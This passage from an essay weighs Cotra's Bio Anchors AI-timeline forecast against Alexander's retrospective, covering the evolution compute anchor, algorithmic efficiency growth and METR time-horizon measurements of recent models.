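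That date is still a forecast, and events have not yet shown Cotra's median of 2052 to be wrong. When Alexander calls her bottom line twenty years too late, he is comparing it with what informed people now expect. The growth rates are firmer evidence, though algorithmic progress is hard to measure and part of Epoch's series is projected.

The retrospective also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, although Cotra's report says 10^41. The discrepancy makes almost no difference to the retrospective's argument. Four more orders of magnitude would delay the anchor's date by about seven years at the slower rate or four at the faster rate, but would hardly move the middle of the whole forecast. Alexander thinks the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that the estimate barely changes if every anchor is removed except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

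Some readers found that defence unconvincing. They argued that if one estimate comes almost entirely from nematodes and another extreme estimate cancels it out, both are reasons to distrust the method. This is a good objection to averaging, but it doesn't affect the upper bound. If nematodes contributed nothing to the evolution of human intelligence, a rerun could leave them out, so the total is even more likely to be an overestimate.

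Critics also disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right. Alexander notes that the new kind of AI Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, and that progress has come mostly from more computation and better algorithms of a familiar kind. But Yudkowsky had also reasoned that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones sooner, and his shorter timelines now look better than Cotra's original ones. His defenders add that the models developed around 2024 that use more computation to reason before they answer are a good example of the change he had in mind. Others reply that using much more computation to answer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it has not replaced growth in training. Neither side's case depends on how much computation evolution used.

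Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had identified much of the problem in 2022. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes him as also saying that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges that change over time. Cotra had spread her uncertainty about the evolution anchor over many orders of magnitude, but she gave no comparable range to a growth rate that compounds every year.

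### What present systems show

By Cotra's figures, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. Even a model trained with a hundred times as much would have used less than a trillionth of evolution's total of 10^41 FLOP. If that total were a good central estimate of the computation needed to produce all the abilities that evolution produced, such models should be able to do almost nothing.

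Today's AI models do a good deal of skilled work. METR, which tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. When Alexander wrote his retrospective in early 2026, that figure was approaching one day for the best models. In May, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest time METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

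These results are also evidence against the long-horizon anchor. METR's measure differs from Cotra's horizon length, because it describes the tasks a finished model can do rather than the tasks it needs in training. But developers trained these models largely to predict text, and on tasks much shorter than a year. If such training produces a system that can do tasks that take a person two working days, learning to do long tasks does not always require equally long training tasks. Alexander doubts that general intelligence will require a horizon of years, since most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do.

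However, if algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, ten times the lifetime anchor's median. Grok 4 did not change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By the reasoning Cotra used to rule out the lowest figures, this should shift some weight from the lifetime anchor to the higher ones, including evolution's. The shift towards evolution's anchor is small, because 10^29 is twelve orders of magnitude below its 10^41 and several other anchors lie in between.

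A defender of the evolution anchor could argue that models have acquired the easier abilities first. Under Cotra's hypothesis, some critical ability, such as learning from few examples, might appear only after an enormous search. Models could then do well on a wide range of tasks at 10^27 FLOP and still lack that ability at 10^35. What present systems can do doesn't rule this out, particularly because they trained on human text, which already contains so much of what evolution and culture produced.

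This defence makes the anchor depend on what models still cannot do. They have trouble making lasting improvements from a small amount of new experience, and that could turn out to be the critical ability. But researchers can work on it with gradient descent, external memory and ordinary experiments, starting from models that already learn new tasks within a prompt. 10^41 FLOP would be the central estimate only if all of these methods failed and the only way left to find a better learner were a search about as inefficient as natural selection.
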